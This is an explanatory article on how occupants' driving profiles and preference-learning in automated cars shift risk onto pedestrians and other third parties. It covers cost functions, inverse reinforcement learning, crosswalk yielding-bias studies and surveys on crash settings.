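# Pedestrians and other third parties when a self-driving car's occupants choose how it drives

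## What is an ethics setting, and who are the third parties?

An automated car uses software to steer, brake and accelerate for some or all of a trip. Suppose one is approaching a pedestrian crossing on a city street where a parked van hides the kerb. Nobody is in view. If the car keeps its speed, its occupants save perhaps three seconds. If it slows, it has room to stop should someone step out from behind the van. Both speeds are under the limit. Engineers have to choose an approach speed, or a method for setting one, and their choice applies at every such crossing their cars pass.

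The car's occupants, including a driver who only supervises, may influence that speed, either because they picked a setting or because the software adapted to them. A third party is anyone outside the car whom it puts at risk and who has no control over how it drives, such as the pedestrian behind the van or a child in the back of the car in the next lane. Pedestrians and cyclists are also vulnerable road users, meaning they have no protective vehicle body around them, so a small change in a passing car's speed or clearance can matter far more to them than to people in another car.

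An ethics setting is any adjustable part of the car's software that changes how much risk each person in or around the car carries. Soltanzadeh, Galliott and Jevglevskaja (2020), in *Customizable Ethics Settings for Building Resilience and Narrowing the Responsibility Gap*, describe ethics settings as a way for people to program morally significant decisions into autonomous machines, and call the settings customizable when the machine's users make those decisions. A control without a moral label can also be an ethics setting. For example, one marked "hurried" can shift risk onto a pedestrian.

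### Three ways for occupants to shape the driving

The most direct setting would let the occupant tell the car whom to protect in a crash. Lin (2014), in *Here's a terrible idea*, imagined a dial for this and, as the title suggests, opposed it. One customer might set the car to value his own life above all others, another might want all lives to count the same, and another might want to minimize her own legal liability and costs. One of Lin's worries is that a manufacturer who gives users this choice may shift all the responsibility onto them. Such a dial would be a personal ethics setting, as opposed to a mandatory one that the law fixes for every car. No car on sale appears to have such a dial.

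Driving profiles, by contrast, are already in cars. A profile is a menu option, such as cautious or hurried, that adjusts the car's speed, the gaps it leaves and its lane changes. Tesla's owner's manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* lists five, from Sloth to Mad Max. A related control, the speed offset, sets how far the car may exceed the speed limit it has recognised.

Software can also learn preferences without a menu. Hyundai Motor Group announced a cruise control that learns the driver's habits and drives the same way, and Kia, which belongs to the group, now describes a function of this kind in its owner's manual. According to the manual page *Based on driving style*, the system follows the driver's usual distance to other vehicles, acceleration and reaction speed. It learns only while the human is driving and keeps updating, and the driver can adjust each element by hand. The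 function is narrow, and the third parties it affects most are probably the people in the car ahead. Still, a driver who habitually follows closely teaches the system to do the same, presumably within limits that Kia sets. Tesla has a broader aim. An August 2026 report on owners' complaints about speed control, by the Chinese technology site IT之家, described the company as training its software to suit the personal preferences of the people in the car.

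Someone turning Lin's dial would at least have to consider who bears the risk, while someone picking a profile is more likely thinking about arriving on time. A driver whose habits the car has copied may never have made a choice.

### Supervised cars and robotaxis

How much this matters for people outside the car depends on whether a person or the system is driving. According to Stony Brook University's *Automotive Ethics Glossary*, the engineering standards body SAE International defines six levels of driving automation, 0 to 5, in its standard J3016. Level 0 has no automation. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance: the car handles either steering or speed at Level 1 and both at Level 2, but a human must watch the road the whole time. Automated driving in the strict sense begins at Level 3, where the system drives under stated conditions and may prompt a person to take over. A Level 4 car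 doesn't need a person to take over within its permitted area, and a Level 5 car would be able to drive anywhere a human could.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system despite its name, and the driver remains responsible at all times, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD changed its mind mid-intersection* (2026). Kia also lists its learning cruise control under driver assistance. Cars with these profiles and learned preferences therefore still have a driver who could brake for the van. This eases the problem for pedestrians only while the driver is paying attention, and a driver who chose a brisk profile is unlikely to overrule it for being brisk.

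In a robotaxi, a driverless taxi, the company that runs the fleet determines how the car drives, and the rider mostly just chooses a destination. Traffic law was slow to adapt to this. In September 2025, a police officer in San Bruno, California, watched a Waymo robotaxi make an illegal U-turn and could only notify the company. Under state rules in force since 1 July 2026, police can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company, which effectively counts as the driver, according to Teslarati's *Tesla revises new Intervention Reporting system with Full Self-Driving* (2026). One advantage for a pedestrian is that a single identifiable party chose the approach speed, though it may not have chosen well, since a fleet operator also gains from quicker trips. The hardest case for third parties would be a privately owned car that needs no supervision but still lets its owner choose how it drives.

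### What the crossing looks like in numbers

Planning software typically generates many trajectories, each a candidate path with its speeds over the next few seconds. It scores them with a formula called a cost function, and the car drives the one with the lowest score. A much simplified cost function might be:

cost = *a* × delay + *b* × discomfort + *c* × risk to occupants + *d* × risk to third parties

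Risk here is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected severity of the harm. The letters are weights. Raising *a* makes the car pass the van faster, and raising *d* makes it slow down. If the software learned to drive from examples, engineers may not be able to identify *d* in it, but the car's behaviour still reflects some trade-off.

*Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) describes an example from a Google patent in which an automated car is waiting behind a large truck that blocks its view of the traffic light. The car could move into the left lane to see better. The patent calculates a penalty for each bad event by multiplying its magnitude by its probability. Hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road has a magnitude of 100,000, the largest on the list, but a probability of only 0.001%, so the penalty is 1. A collision from behind in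 the left lane has a tenth of the magnitude and thirty times the probability, so the penalty is 3. Losing a useful camera view (magnitude 10, probability 10%) has a penalty of 1, the same as hitting the pedestrian. Goodall notes that these magnitudes are only examples. They still show that placing a high value on a pedestrian's life doesn't guarantee her much protection, because a low estimate of the chance that she is there can cancel it.

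The same method works with dollar values. Goodall cites US Department of Transportation values of $9.4 million for preventing a death and $13.30 for an hour of one person's travel time. For the van with one occupant, three seconds are therefore worth about 1.1 cents. If only deaths are counted, slowing is worthwhile whenever it cuts the chance of killing a pedestrian by more than about one in 850 million. If the software values a hurried occupant's time ten times as highly, the threshold rises to about one in 85 million.

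Those probabilities are tiny, but there are many crossings. If a million cars each pass ten such vans a day, and every approach is exactly at the threshold for ordinary travel time, not slowing saves the occupants about three million hours a year and kills about four pedestrians. At the hurried occupant's threshold, it kills about forty. The inputs are invented, apart from the official values, and real risks at a hidden kerb could be much higher or lower. By those official values, three million hours saved offset four deaths, but the occupants get all of the time and everyone killed is a pedestrian.

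Goodall sees this as a weakness of risk management, which counts all lives as equivalent although not everyone benefits equally from the risk. He illustrates it with another patent, in which a car in the middle lane of a freeway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. To maximise overall safety, it shifts towards the small car, presumably because a crash with the small car would be less severe. Over millions of miles, the drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes than the truck drivers. This moves risk from one group to another "without anyone's consent", and it happens without any occupant adjusting a setting.

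### From crash dilemmas to everyday risk

Basl and Behrends observe in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* that public and academic discussion has been dominated by how to program cars for accidents and whether "trolley cases" can help. In the original trolley case, a thought experiment the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In a common car version, a child runs into the road by a tunnel, and the car can either hit the child or swerve into the tunnel entrance and kill its occupant.

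Goodall wants the debate to move on from such cases, but he gives a good reason for keeping them as a test. If a car programmed to maximise overall safety must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet, it will always hit the one with the helmet. Many people would find that unfair. The situation may almost never occur, but it shows a fault in a rule that sounds sensible and that cars would also follow in ordinary driving.

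Trolley cases leave out uncertainty. Goodall describes a car whose software estimates a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the sidewalk ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a 98% chance that the blind spot is clear. Multiplying the pedestrian figures gives a 63% chance of a person in the road, against a 2% chance of a vehicle in the blind spot. Whether to change lanes then depends on how likely and how bad each collision would be. The tunnel case doesn't require that kind of judgement, because each option leads to a certain death. It also assumes, oddly, that the car cannot avoid a collision but still has enough control to determine who dies.

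The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2018 for looking at everyday driving instead, using examples such as the poorly visible crossing. In a popular version of the argument, he called extreme situations a distraction. In his view, questions about crosswalks and traffic concern everyone in a city, so a city or society has to agree on the answers. Goodall's reason has more to do with repetition. Where a car sits in its lane, how much room it leaves a pedestrian and how closely it follows all carry some risk of a crash. Once software fixes these choices, any imbalance in that risk produces a corresponding number of real crashes.

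*Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) discusses the crossing and contrasts it with emergencies such as a sudden cut-in, where avoiding a collision is good for everybody. The researchers then put another everyday conflict to 18 experts on automated vehicles, twelve from academia and six from industry. A car carrying a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. Double yellow lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty. The experts consistently put safety first, were flexible about the traffic rule, and weighed efficiency, comfort and public acceptance against each other. These are specialists' views, and cyclists might have answered differently.

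The everyday focus seems the more useful for third parties, mostly because it covers controls that occupants already have. They can select a hurried driving profile with a tap, while Lin's dial isn't something anyone can buy.

### Serving the user and serving everyone affected

The conflict at the crossing is one case of a more general conflict. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) start from the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want, and ask which people. A system has *direct alignment* when its goals are consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on anyone else. It has *social alignment* when its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everybody it affects. The gap between the two consists of what economists call externalities, which are effects on people who have not agreed to them and whom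 the beneficiary does not compensate.

*Aligned with Whom?* illustrates the difference between direct and social alignment with the example of Mark, who builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network. The system increases political polarization. If that dismays Mark, the failure is one of direct alignment, because the system isn't doing what he wants. If he finds out and carries on, the system is doing what he wants and the failure is one of social alignment. Similarly, if a car's occupant cares about pedestrians and finds that it passes them too fast, the car isn't doing what she wants. If she doesn't mind, the car hasn't failed her, but the pedestrians face the same risk.

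The operator of a car is harder to identify. Korinek and Balwit use the word for whoever creates, operates and controls a system, and concede that these could be different entities. A robotaxi's fleet company comes close to fitting this definition. In a private car with selectable driving profiles, the manufacturer writes the software and the occupant selects among its behaviours, so each can say the other chose the speed.

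The problem is clearest when a car learns its occupant's preferences. *Aligned with Whom?* mentions inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that infers the goals that would explain a person's behaviour, as a way to work out what the person wants and convey it to the machine in one step. A car that did this perfectly would approach the van as its occupant would. Direct alignment takes account of other people only to the extent that the person setting the goals is altruistic, so the car would give the pedestrian whatever weight its occupant gives to strangers.

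*Aligned with Whom?* requires a socially aligned system only to give harm to others its proper weight, not to remove all risk, which for a car would mean hardly driving. The paper acknowledges that society often has no clear ranking to determine that weight. It traces failures of social alignment partly to operators who break existing norms and partly to norms that do not yet cover a new kind of harm. A car set to exceed the speed limit breaks a norm that everyone knows, but one that passes the van a little faster than it should, at a legal speed and with nobody in view, may break no rule that a police officer could cite.

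## Does a car that learns from its occupants neglect people outside it?

Engineers often let automated cars learn from people because nobody can write a rule for every street. How fast such a car approaches a parked van may depend on how its owner used to drive, or on which trips a passenger enjoyed, possibly without anyone having considered a pedestrian behind the van. This doesn't necessarily harm pedestrians, since the car can also learn considerate drivers' habits. But these methods can lead to neglect in several ways, and recent research on personalised driving has done little to measure it.

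### How the software learns

The simplest method is imitation learning, which trains software to copy recorded human driving. Each training example pairs a situation (camera images, the car's speed, the positions of other road users) with what the human driver did. Training adjusts a neural network until its output is close to the human's. *STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes some known weaknesses: small errors accumulate, and a network can confuse different ways of handling the same situation. If half the drivers at a junction wait for oncoming traffic and half turn ahead of it, a blend of the two could be worse than either.

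A car can learn by imitation without anyone putting a value on a pedestrian's safety. It will tend to slow at hidden kerbs if the recorded drivers did, and probably won't if they didn't.

To infer a driver's goals by inverse reinforcement learning, engineers first choose features that describe a trajectory, such as its delay, how hard the car brakes and the risk to a pedestrian. They then assume that the probability of a driver choosing a trajectory is proportional to exp(*w*·*f*), where *f* is the list of feature values and *w* the list of weights. A driver therefore usually picks a trajectory with a high weighted sum *w*·*f*, but sometimes picks a worse one. The software searches for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. Engineers can then reverse the signs of these weights, since a lower cost is better, and use them in the car's cost function to score trajectories that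 the driver never faced.

Much the same formula works when people judge driving instead of demonstrating it. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability that a passenger prefers trip A to trip B as exp(*w*·*r*<sub>A</sub>) / (exp(*w*·*r*<sub>A</sub>) + exp(*w*·*r*<sub>B</sub>)), where *r* describes how fast, smooth and free of motion sickness each trip was. The controller starts with equal weights *w* on these three qualities and updates them after each batch of comparisons. The researchers assume that cabin equipment can measure an emotion score and that the passenger prefers the trip with the higher average score, so the passenger doesn't have to fill in a form.

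*Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a more general form of this tuning. Engineers turn a limited number of human judgements into a training signal, then use it to adjust a model towards what people prefer while keeping its existing skills.

Takeovers are another form of feedback. When a supervising driver takes over, the log records both what the car planned and what the driver did instead. *TakeAD* (2025) first trains the model to copy the expert's interventions, then trains it further towards the expert's preferences in those situations.

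### Two drivers and one crossing

Inverse reinforcement learning makes the inheritance easiest to see, because it expresses a driver's consideration as a number. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at the crossing and yielding to her costs the driver 4 seconds. The driver's other choices, such as when to overtake, have already fixed the weight on delay at 0.5 per second, so yielding has a cost of 2. Driving on has a cost of *w*, the weight on the pedestrian's risk, if the extra risk from one such pass counts as one unit. The formula then gives:

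P(yield) = exp(−2) / (exp(−2) + exp(−*w*)) = 1 / (1 + exp(2 − *w*))

Rearranging it gives *w* = 2 + ln(P / (1 − P)). The implied weight is about 1.6 for a driver who yields 40% of the time and about 4.2 for one who yields 90% of the time. The first driver values sparing a pedestrian this risk at about 3.2 seconds of delay, and the second at about 8.4 seconds.

The weights also determine what the two cars do at crossings where their drivers left no record. If each car reproduces its driver's probabilities, it yields as follows:

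| Delay from yielding | Car trained on the 40% driver | Car trained on the 90% driver |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 64% | 96% |
| 4 seconds | 40% | 90% |
| 8 seconds | 8% | 55% |

A planner that always drives the lowest-cost trajectory would widen the gap. At the 4-second crossing, the first car's cost is 1.6 for driving on and 2 for yielding, so it would never yield, even though its owner stopped there four times in ten. The second car would always yield.

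The number also doesn't reflect why the driver behaved as he did. Someone who drove past because he was looking at his phone gets the same 1.6 as someone who saw the pedestrian and didn't care. The figures are invented, and real planners have safeguards that this example lacks, but the method is meant to set the car's weights from a driver's record in this way.

### When the features leave pedestrians out

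Software can learn weights only for the factors engineers have included. If the pedestrian's risk is removed from the example and the weight on delay stays at 0.5 per second, the formula predicts that both drivers yield 12% of the time. A planner that picks the lowest-cost action then never yields for either driver, even though the second driver yielded nine times out of ten.

If the software may also refit the weight on delay, it can fit a driver who yields 90% of the time only by concluding that she enjoys being delayed, at about 0.55 per second, so her car would drive needlessly slowly on empty roads.

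A realistic design keeps collision avoidance outside the part of the software that learns, so occupants can't teach the car to disregard crashes. Mo and colleagues fix the weight on collision risk while the weights on speed, comfort and motion sickness adapt, and a separate safety supervisor can override the planned command. The supervisor intervened in 1.6% of the frames during learning. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) similarly has a core driving reward that user preferences cannot alter, alongside adjustable weights for aggressiveness, comfort, speed and efficiency.

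That does protect people outside the car, but how much depends on the details of the fixed part. The controller from Mo and colleagues adds no penalty for collision risk as long as the predicted time to a collision is at least five seconds. Beyond that margin, the passenger's tastes and the vehicle's physical limits determine how the car drives. The formula also doesn't account for how badly anyone would be hurt. The researchers tested it on a straight three-lane highway with 18 other vehicles, where leaving out pedestrians makes sense. On a city street, the same formula would leave out a person hidden behind a van, because the car computes times to collision only for road users it knows about.

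Rewarding a car for comfort can be just as one-sided. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a comfort mode that rewards long following distances and penalizes the square of the jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Separate terms cover speed, traffic rules and collisions. The jerk penalty reflects what people inside the car feel. It might help pedestrians by favoring early, gentle braking, but it might also make the car less likely to brake hard for someone it detected late, unless the collision term is large enough to outweigh it.

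The system from Liu and colleagues includes third parties among its features, but it treats driving closer to other vehicles as more aggressive, not as something to avoid at every setting. The user sets a slider from −1 (conservative) to 1 (aggressive), and the car drives accordingly. The researchers taught the software what "aggressive" means with a scoring rule. Speed and heavy use of the throttle raise the score. When another vehicle is within 20 metres, being closer to it also raises the score, as does moving away from the lane line to overtake. A user who moves the slider up is therefore partly asking for less room around other people's cars. The rule doesn't mention pedestrians or cyclists, and the researchers' scenarios are turns at intersections and overtaking on a straight road, all with vehicles.

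Another problem, which the slider's designers acknowledge, is that the same setting can seem more or less aggressive to the same driver depending on the road. Drivers may therefore have to adjust it often. A driver who chose a setting on a fast road and forgot about it could still be using it on a street with a school.

### When the recorded drivers were unfair

Adding pedestrians to the features doesn't help much if the drivers the car learned from treated some pedestrians worse than others. There is field evidence that drivers do this. For *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2014) sent three Black men and three White men to a marked mid-block crosswalk without a signal, across two lanes of one-way traffic in downtown Portland, Oregon. The men were all in their twenties, similar in height and build, and dressed identically. Each man stepped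 up to the kerb, turned slightly towards the traffic, tried to make eye contact and waited until a driver clearly yielded. Two observers out of the drivers' sight counted the cars and timed the wait.

Over 88 usable trials, an average of 2.02 cars passed a Black pedestrian before one yielded, compared with 0.98 for a White pedestrian. Black pedestrians waited an average of 9.79 seconds, 32% longer than the 7.40 seconds for White pedestrians. Both differences were statistically significant. The driver count was 168 in the report and 173 in the version published the following year (Goddard, Kahn and Adkins, 2015), but the main results were the same.

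The first approaching driver stopped in 55.6% of trials with a White pedestrian and 48.8% with a Black one, a gap that could easily be chance. The disparity built up afterwards, with 45.2% of Black pedestrians having to wait for two or more cars, compared with 22.2% of White pedestrians. Goddard and colleagues suggest that drivers may copy the car in front, taking its failure to stop as evidence that stopping isn't necessary. This would matter for imitation learning, because a recording of the third driver would include the failure to stop but might not include the earlier cars that prompted it.

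The averages convert very roughly into the weights used in the yielding example. If every driver had decided independently, about one in three would have stopped for a Black pedestrian and one in two for a White one. With the same 4 seconds and the same value of delay, the implied weights on the pedestrian's risk are about 1.3 and 2.0. The drivers evidently did not decide independently, so these numbers only indicate how large a difference a dataset might contain.

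The study calls for some caution because it used one crosswalk in one city, and with three men in each group, some difference between them other than race could have contributed to the result. It also tested courtesy more than compliance with the law, because Oregon requires a driver to stop only once the pedestrian has stepped into the crosswalk, and the men stayed on the kerb. However, courtesy is the kind of behaviour that a car would have to learn from people, because the law doesn't specify it.

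Characteristics other than race also seem to matter. Goddard and colleagues cite earlier studies in which drivers yielded more often to pedestrians carrying a cane, Israeli drivers were more likely to yield to people of their own age group, and drivers of high-status cars were less likely to yield. The Portland group has since extended its work to gender, according to *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, a webinar summary from TREC, the university's transportation research centre.

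A car might reproduce some of this unequal treatment, but that is an inference, and it probably depends on how the car learns. A network that learns directly from camera images could link a pedestrian's appearance to yielding if the training data contain such a link. A system with a single weight on "risk to pedestrian" cannot distinguish between people in that way, so it would average the drivers' behaviour and give everyone a little less consideration than the best-treated pedestrians received. But if it learned separate weights for different neighbourhoods, it could still treat pedestrians unequally depending on where they are.

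Goddard and colleagues propose making stopping mandatory for human drivers where it is now discretionary, for example with signals that pedestrians activate. The equivalent for a self-driving car would be a yielding rule that learning from its occupants can't change. A car with such a rule could treat pedestrians more equally than the Portland drivers did, so automation wouldn't necessarily make existing bias worse. Fixed rules could also keep the car from learning other common habits, such as rolling through stop signs, which Tesla once built into its software and later had to remove in a recall.

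### When only the people inside can complain

A passenger who dislikes the ride can give it a low rating or take over the driving, but a pedestrian who had to step back onto the kerb cannot do either.

The study by Mo and colleagues uses three simulated passengers, and none of the formulas for their emotion scores has a term for anyone outside the car. Alice's score equals the car's speed. Bob's is speed minus penalties for acceleration, cornering forces and motion sickness. Zoey likes speed until she begins to feel sick, when her score drops sharply. The researchers describe these profiles as test cases, not as models of real people, who might well be upset by a near miss. But they still measure success by the passenger's emotion score, which improved in seven of nine scenarios. A car tuned by that measure would learn about a frightened cyclist only if the passenger noticed and minded.

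The evidence from takeovers is more mixed. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, used 11,162 takeovers from supervised cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each recording covers the 30 seconds before and after the driver intervened. In one, the driver took over when the car wasn't giving enough room to a sanitation worker entering its path. The worker couldn't rate the car, but the driver's action became training data on his behalf. This is direct evidence that feedback from inside the car can protect people outside it.

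Most of the takeovers had other causes, however. Navigation accounted for 35.8% of the raw logs and lane changes for 33.5%. Obstacle avoidance, the category that would include the sanitation worker, made up 22.3%. These figures don't measure how many interventions were for another person's benefit.

Ren and colleagues recognise that takeovers are imperfect evidence. Drivers intervene too late, or when the car's plan was fine, so copying them would reinforce slow reactions and discourage good manoeuvres. Their method shifts the human's correction earlier in half-second steps to create examples of a more timely response. It also adds variations of the car's own plans in case the intervention was unnecessary. A trained scorer then ranks the candidates, and one of them replaces the recorded trajectory only if it scores higher by a set margin. The replacements apply only to the six seconds before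 a takeover. In test scenes reconstructed from real recordings, the success rate rose from 70.87% for the original model to 81.60%, compared with 75.30% for direct imitation.

That is a substantial improvement, and some of it presumably benefits third parties. But the scorer learned partly from the same logs, with the six seconds before a takeover used as bad examples and ordinary driving without a takeover used as examples to copy. If the car should have yielded at the crossing but the pedestrian stepped back and the driver did nothing, the log contains no takeover, so the car's behaviour counts as acceptable. If the car instead waits properly for a slow pedestrian until an impatient driver takes over and edges forward, the waiting becomes the bad example, and shifting the driver's action earlier would make the car set off even sooner. The scorer might reject that candidate, especially if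 its other examples include many patient drivers. Still, everyone who created the data was sitting in the car. How often either case happens is unknown, and takeover logs alone are unlikely to show this because they don't record what the pedestrian thought.

### Considerate drivers and cautious passengers

The Portland results suggest that drivers don't care only about themselves. Averaged over all trials, the first driver to approach stopped 52.3% of the time for a stranger who was still on the kerb, when the law did not require it. Inverse reinforcement learning with the right features would learn a positive weight on pedestrians from this behaviour. Psychologists measure how much weight people give to others' outcomes, which they call social value orientation, and some planners now include it.

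A second reason for optimism is that people may want a car to drive more cautiously than they do. Basu, Yang and colleagues questioned the assumption that aggressive drivers want aggressive cars in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018). In their study, 15 students drove a simulated 9.6-mile route. At a later session, the students rode as passengers through some of the same situations in four driving styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so that participants wouldn't recognise their own driving.

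On average, the participants preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own (*p* = 0.012), but they didn't realise this. Depending on the task, 80% to 93% chose the style they believed was closest to theirs, but 46% to 67% failed to identify their own driving. The correlation between preferred style and perceived own style was 0.86, but the correlation between perceived and actual style was only 0.40. A car that copies its owner's driving may therefore be more aggressive than the owner would like, and one that follows the owner's stated preference may be gentler.

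This finding offers pedestrians limited reassurance. The sample was small and young, and the effect was significant in only two of the four tasks, changing lanes around a slow car and turning left after a red light. In a third task, participants on average chose a style less defensive than their own driving. The participants also had no reason to hurry, and someone late for work might choose differently.

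The definition of "defensive" is a bigger limitation. Basu and colleagues measured it by the distance and time gaps to other vehicles, braking before intersections and speed through them. Lower speeds at intersections would help anyone on foot, but longer gaps mainly protect the occupants and the people in nearby cars. They didn't record whether the car yielded to pedestrians, so the study shows a preference for caution, which doesn't necessarily include consideration for pedestrians. A passenger who hates sudden braking and one who worries about children by the road could give the same ratings on an expressway but want the car to behave quite differently at the van.

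### What studies of personalised driving measure

Research on personalised driving has grown quickly, and much of it aims to make a car drive like a particular person. *StyleDrive* (2025) introduced a large dataset of real driving labelled by style, and reports that including users' preferences brings a model's behaviour significantly closer to that of humans. *Driving Like Yourself* (2026) introduced a dataset of several individual drivers and a system for scoring how well a car matches each one's style. If a driver yields 40% of the time, a measure of this kind gives the car a perfect score for doing the same and no credit for yielding more often.

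The most informative example is the system in *Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), partly because its test scenarios include people outside the car. Thirty drivers each drove twenty scenarios in a simulator. In one, a pedestrian suddenly steps out from behind a parked vehicle, much like the person behind the van. In another, the car must give way to a stream of bicycles. The system learns each driver's long-term style from recordings of these drives and from a questionnaire. It also responds to remarks such as "I'm late for work".

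Those remarks can change the safety margin. During training, the system earns a weighted reward for safety, efficiency and comfort. A large language model proposes the weights for each instruction, and human experts review them. Aggressive instructions raise the weight on efficiency and the preferred speed, and they loosen the threshold for how soon a collision might occur. In the system by Mo and colleagues, by contrast, passengers cannot change the weight on collision risk.

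The car did modestly worse with aggressive instructions than with conservative ones, successfully completing 67.36% of its test routes rather than 71.56%. The researchers ended a run at the first collision, so crashes probably explain part of the gap. The overall driving score also dropped by 3.89%, which Wang and colleagues present as small next to the gain in efficiency. In the emergency-braking scenarios, an aggressive instruction cut the score of the car matched to one fast driver from 95.10 to 84.02, while the cars matched to the other three drivers lost two points or less.

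A second version of the system, with fixed reward weights, succeeded about as often under aggressive instructions (70.97% of routes) as under conservative ones (71.05%). It was also slightly faster on average under aggressive instructions than the fully personalised version. However, its styles were hard to tell apart, and it slowed down much less for a passenger who wanted a gentle ride. The table gives no margins of error, so the exact differences deserve little weight, but the results suggest that the loss of safety came from letting the instruction change the priorities, and that a designer can limit this by keeping some of them fixed.

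It is unclear who was worse off. Wang and colleagues report results by scenario type for some drivers, but not separately for pedestrians or cyclists. A failed run might mean that the car hit a pedestrian, another vehicle or a parked truck, or never reached its destination. Human evaluators who watched clips of the car rated how well it followed the instruction, how efficient and smooth it was, and how safe it seemed, but they did not rate the passenger's safety separately from everyone else's.

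Even collision figures measure only part of the effect on other people. Liu and colleagues report that their system safely completed an average of 92.1% of the distance across 20 simulated scenarios, the best of the automated methods they compared. Avoiding crashes also protects people in other cars, but the figure is for the whole system and doesn't show how it changes as the user raises the slider. It also wouldn't count a driver who had to brake because the car cut in, or a pedestrian who gave up waiting.

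Researchers can train a car to account for the interests of people outside it. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) train a car with a penalty for risk to all road users, including pedestrians and cyclists, and report that this reduces the risk compared with their baselines. They also observe that many reinforcement-learning studies include safety in their rewards but that explicit ethical reasoning remains largely absent. Their system isn't personalised, so the study doesn't test what happens when such a penalty conflicts with an owner's preferences.

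There is less evidence about cars on the road. Tesla's *Version 2025.32.8.20* (2025), a set of release notes, describes a supervised system that sets its speed from the driver's chosen profile, the speed limit and surrounding traffic, with higher maximum speeds for more assertive profiles. The driver selects the profile rather than the car learning it. Kia's cruise control does learn from its driver, but it mostly affects the car ahead. Nobody appears to have shown that a car on public roads became more dangerous to pedestrians by learning from its owner. Simulations show that personal instructions can reduce overall safety, and the yielding studies show that human driving contains unfairness a car could copy. The link between these findings is still an inference, though it would be fairly easy to test. The dataset from Wang and colleagues already includes thirty drivers and a scenario in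 which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle, so researchers could run that scenario with each driver's profile and report how much room the pedestrian gets.

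## What do people choose when they can set the car's priorities?

Psychologists have often asked people whom a driverless car should protect, and whether they would buy one that protects somebody else. Nearly all of these questions concern crashes in which someone is certain to die, so they resemble Lin's dial more than the approach to a parked van. The answers still give some idea of how much weight people would put on strangers' safety if a menu let them decide. They are less selfish than the best-known result suggests, but they change a lot with the wording and the role people imagine for themselves.

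### Approving of a car and wanting to own one

That result comes from the United States. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reported six online surveys with a total of 1,928 participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk and paid 25 cents each. In the first survey (182 people), a car could either kill its one passenger or run over ten pedestrians, and 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger. The same people rated how cars ought to behave on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median rating was 85. Their median guess for how cars would actually behave was 70.

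In the second survey (451 people), only 23% on average approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose considerably with the number of pedestrians saved. Conflicts between one occupant and one pedestrian are probably more common on real streets than conflicts involving several pedestrians.

The third survey asked 259 people how likely they would be to buy each kind of car. Participants imagined riding with another person, in some versions a family member. They still rated sacrificing the passengers as moral, but on a scale up to 100, their median likelihood of buying a car that minimised casualties was 19, compared with 50 for one that protected its passengers even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians. Selfishness doesn't fully describe this preference, because in the family versions the car that minimised casualties would have killed their relative too.

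In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms. The algorithm that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but 33 as a program for respondents to buy. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, in which each person is tempted to benefit from other people's restraint without showing any themselves.

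Respondents generally didn't want the law to require the sacrifice either. In the fifth survey (376 people), average agreement with legally enforcing it was below the midpoint of a 0–100 scale in every scenario. Agreement was highest for an algorithm that saved ten lives, with a 95% confidence interval of 33 to 46. In the sixth survey (393 people), the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it.

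The last comparison is hard to interpret because respondents who pictured an unregulated car could imagine one that would protect them. The gap may therefore reflect both a wish for protection and a dislike of government control. Bonnefon and colleagues also warn that they measured opinion at the very start of a public debate and that it might not last.

### Three settings in the UK and Japan

In *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) used online surveys to offer 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan a personal ethics setting for a driverless car. Participants imagined that in ten years driverless cars would cost the same as ordinary ones and be safer. They then chose what the car they bought should do in a collision: always save the greater number of people, always save its occupants, always save pedestrians, or decide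 at random. Afterwards they chose again, imagining first that a young family member would often ride in the car and then that one would often be a pedestrian.

| Situation the buyer imagined | Setting | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None specified | Save the most lives | 45.7% | 24.6% |
| None specified | Save the occupants | 23.4% | 15.6% |
| None specified | Save pedestrians | 23.4% | 56.9% |
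| Young relative often in the car | Save the occupants | 57% | 40.2% |
| Young relative often on foot | Save pedestrians | 50% | 74.3% |

The setting that protects occupants first came last in Japan and tied for second place in the UK, which suggests that buyers did not mainly want protection for themselves. Most Japanese respondents wanted their own car to put pedestrians first, and 54.6% wanted that setting if every car had to have the same one. In the UK, the most popular setting for every car was saving the most lives, chosen by 55.3%. The gap between what people approve of and what they would buy was therefore much smaller than in the American surveys.

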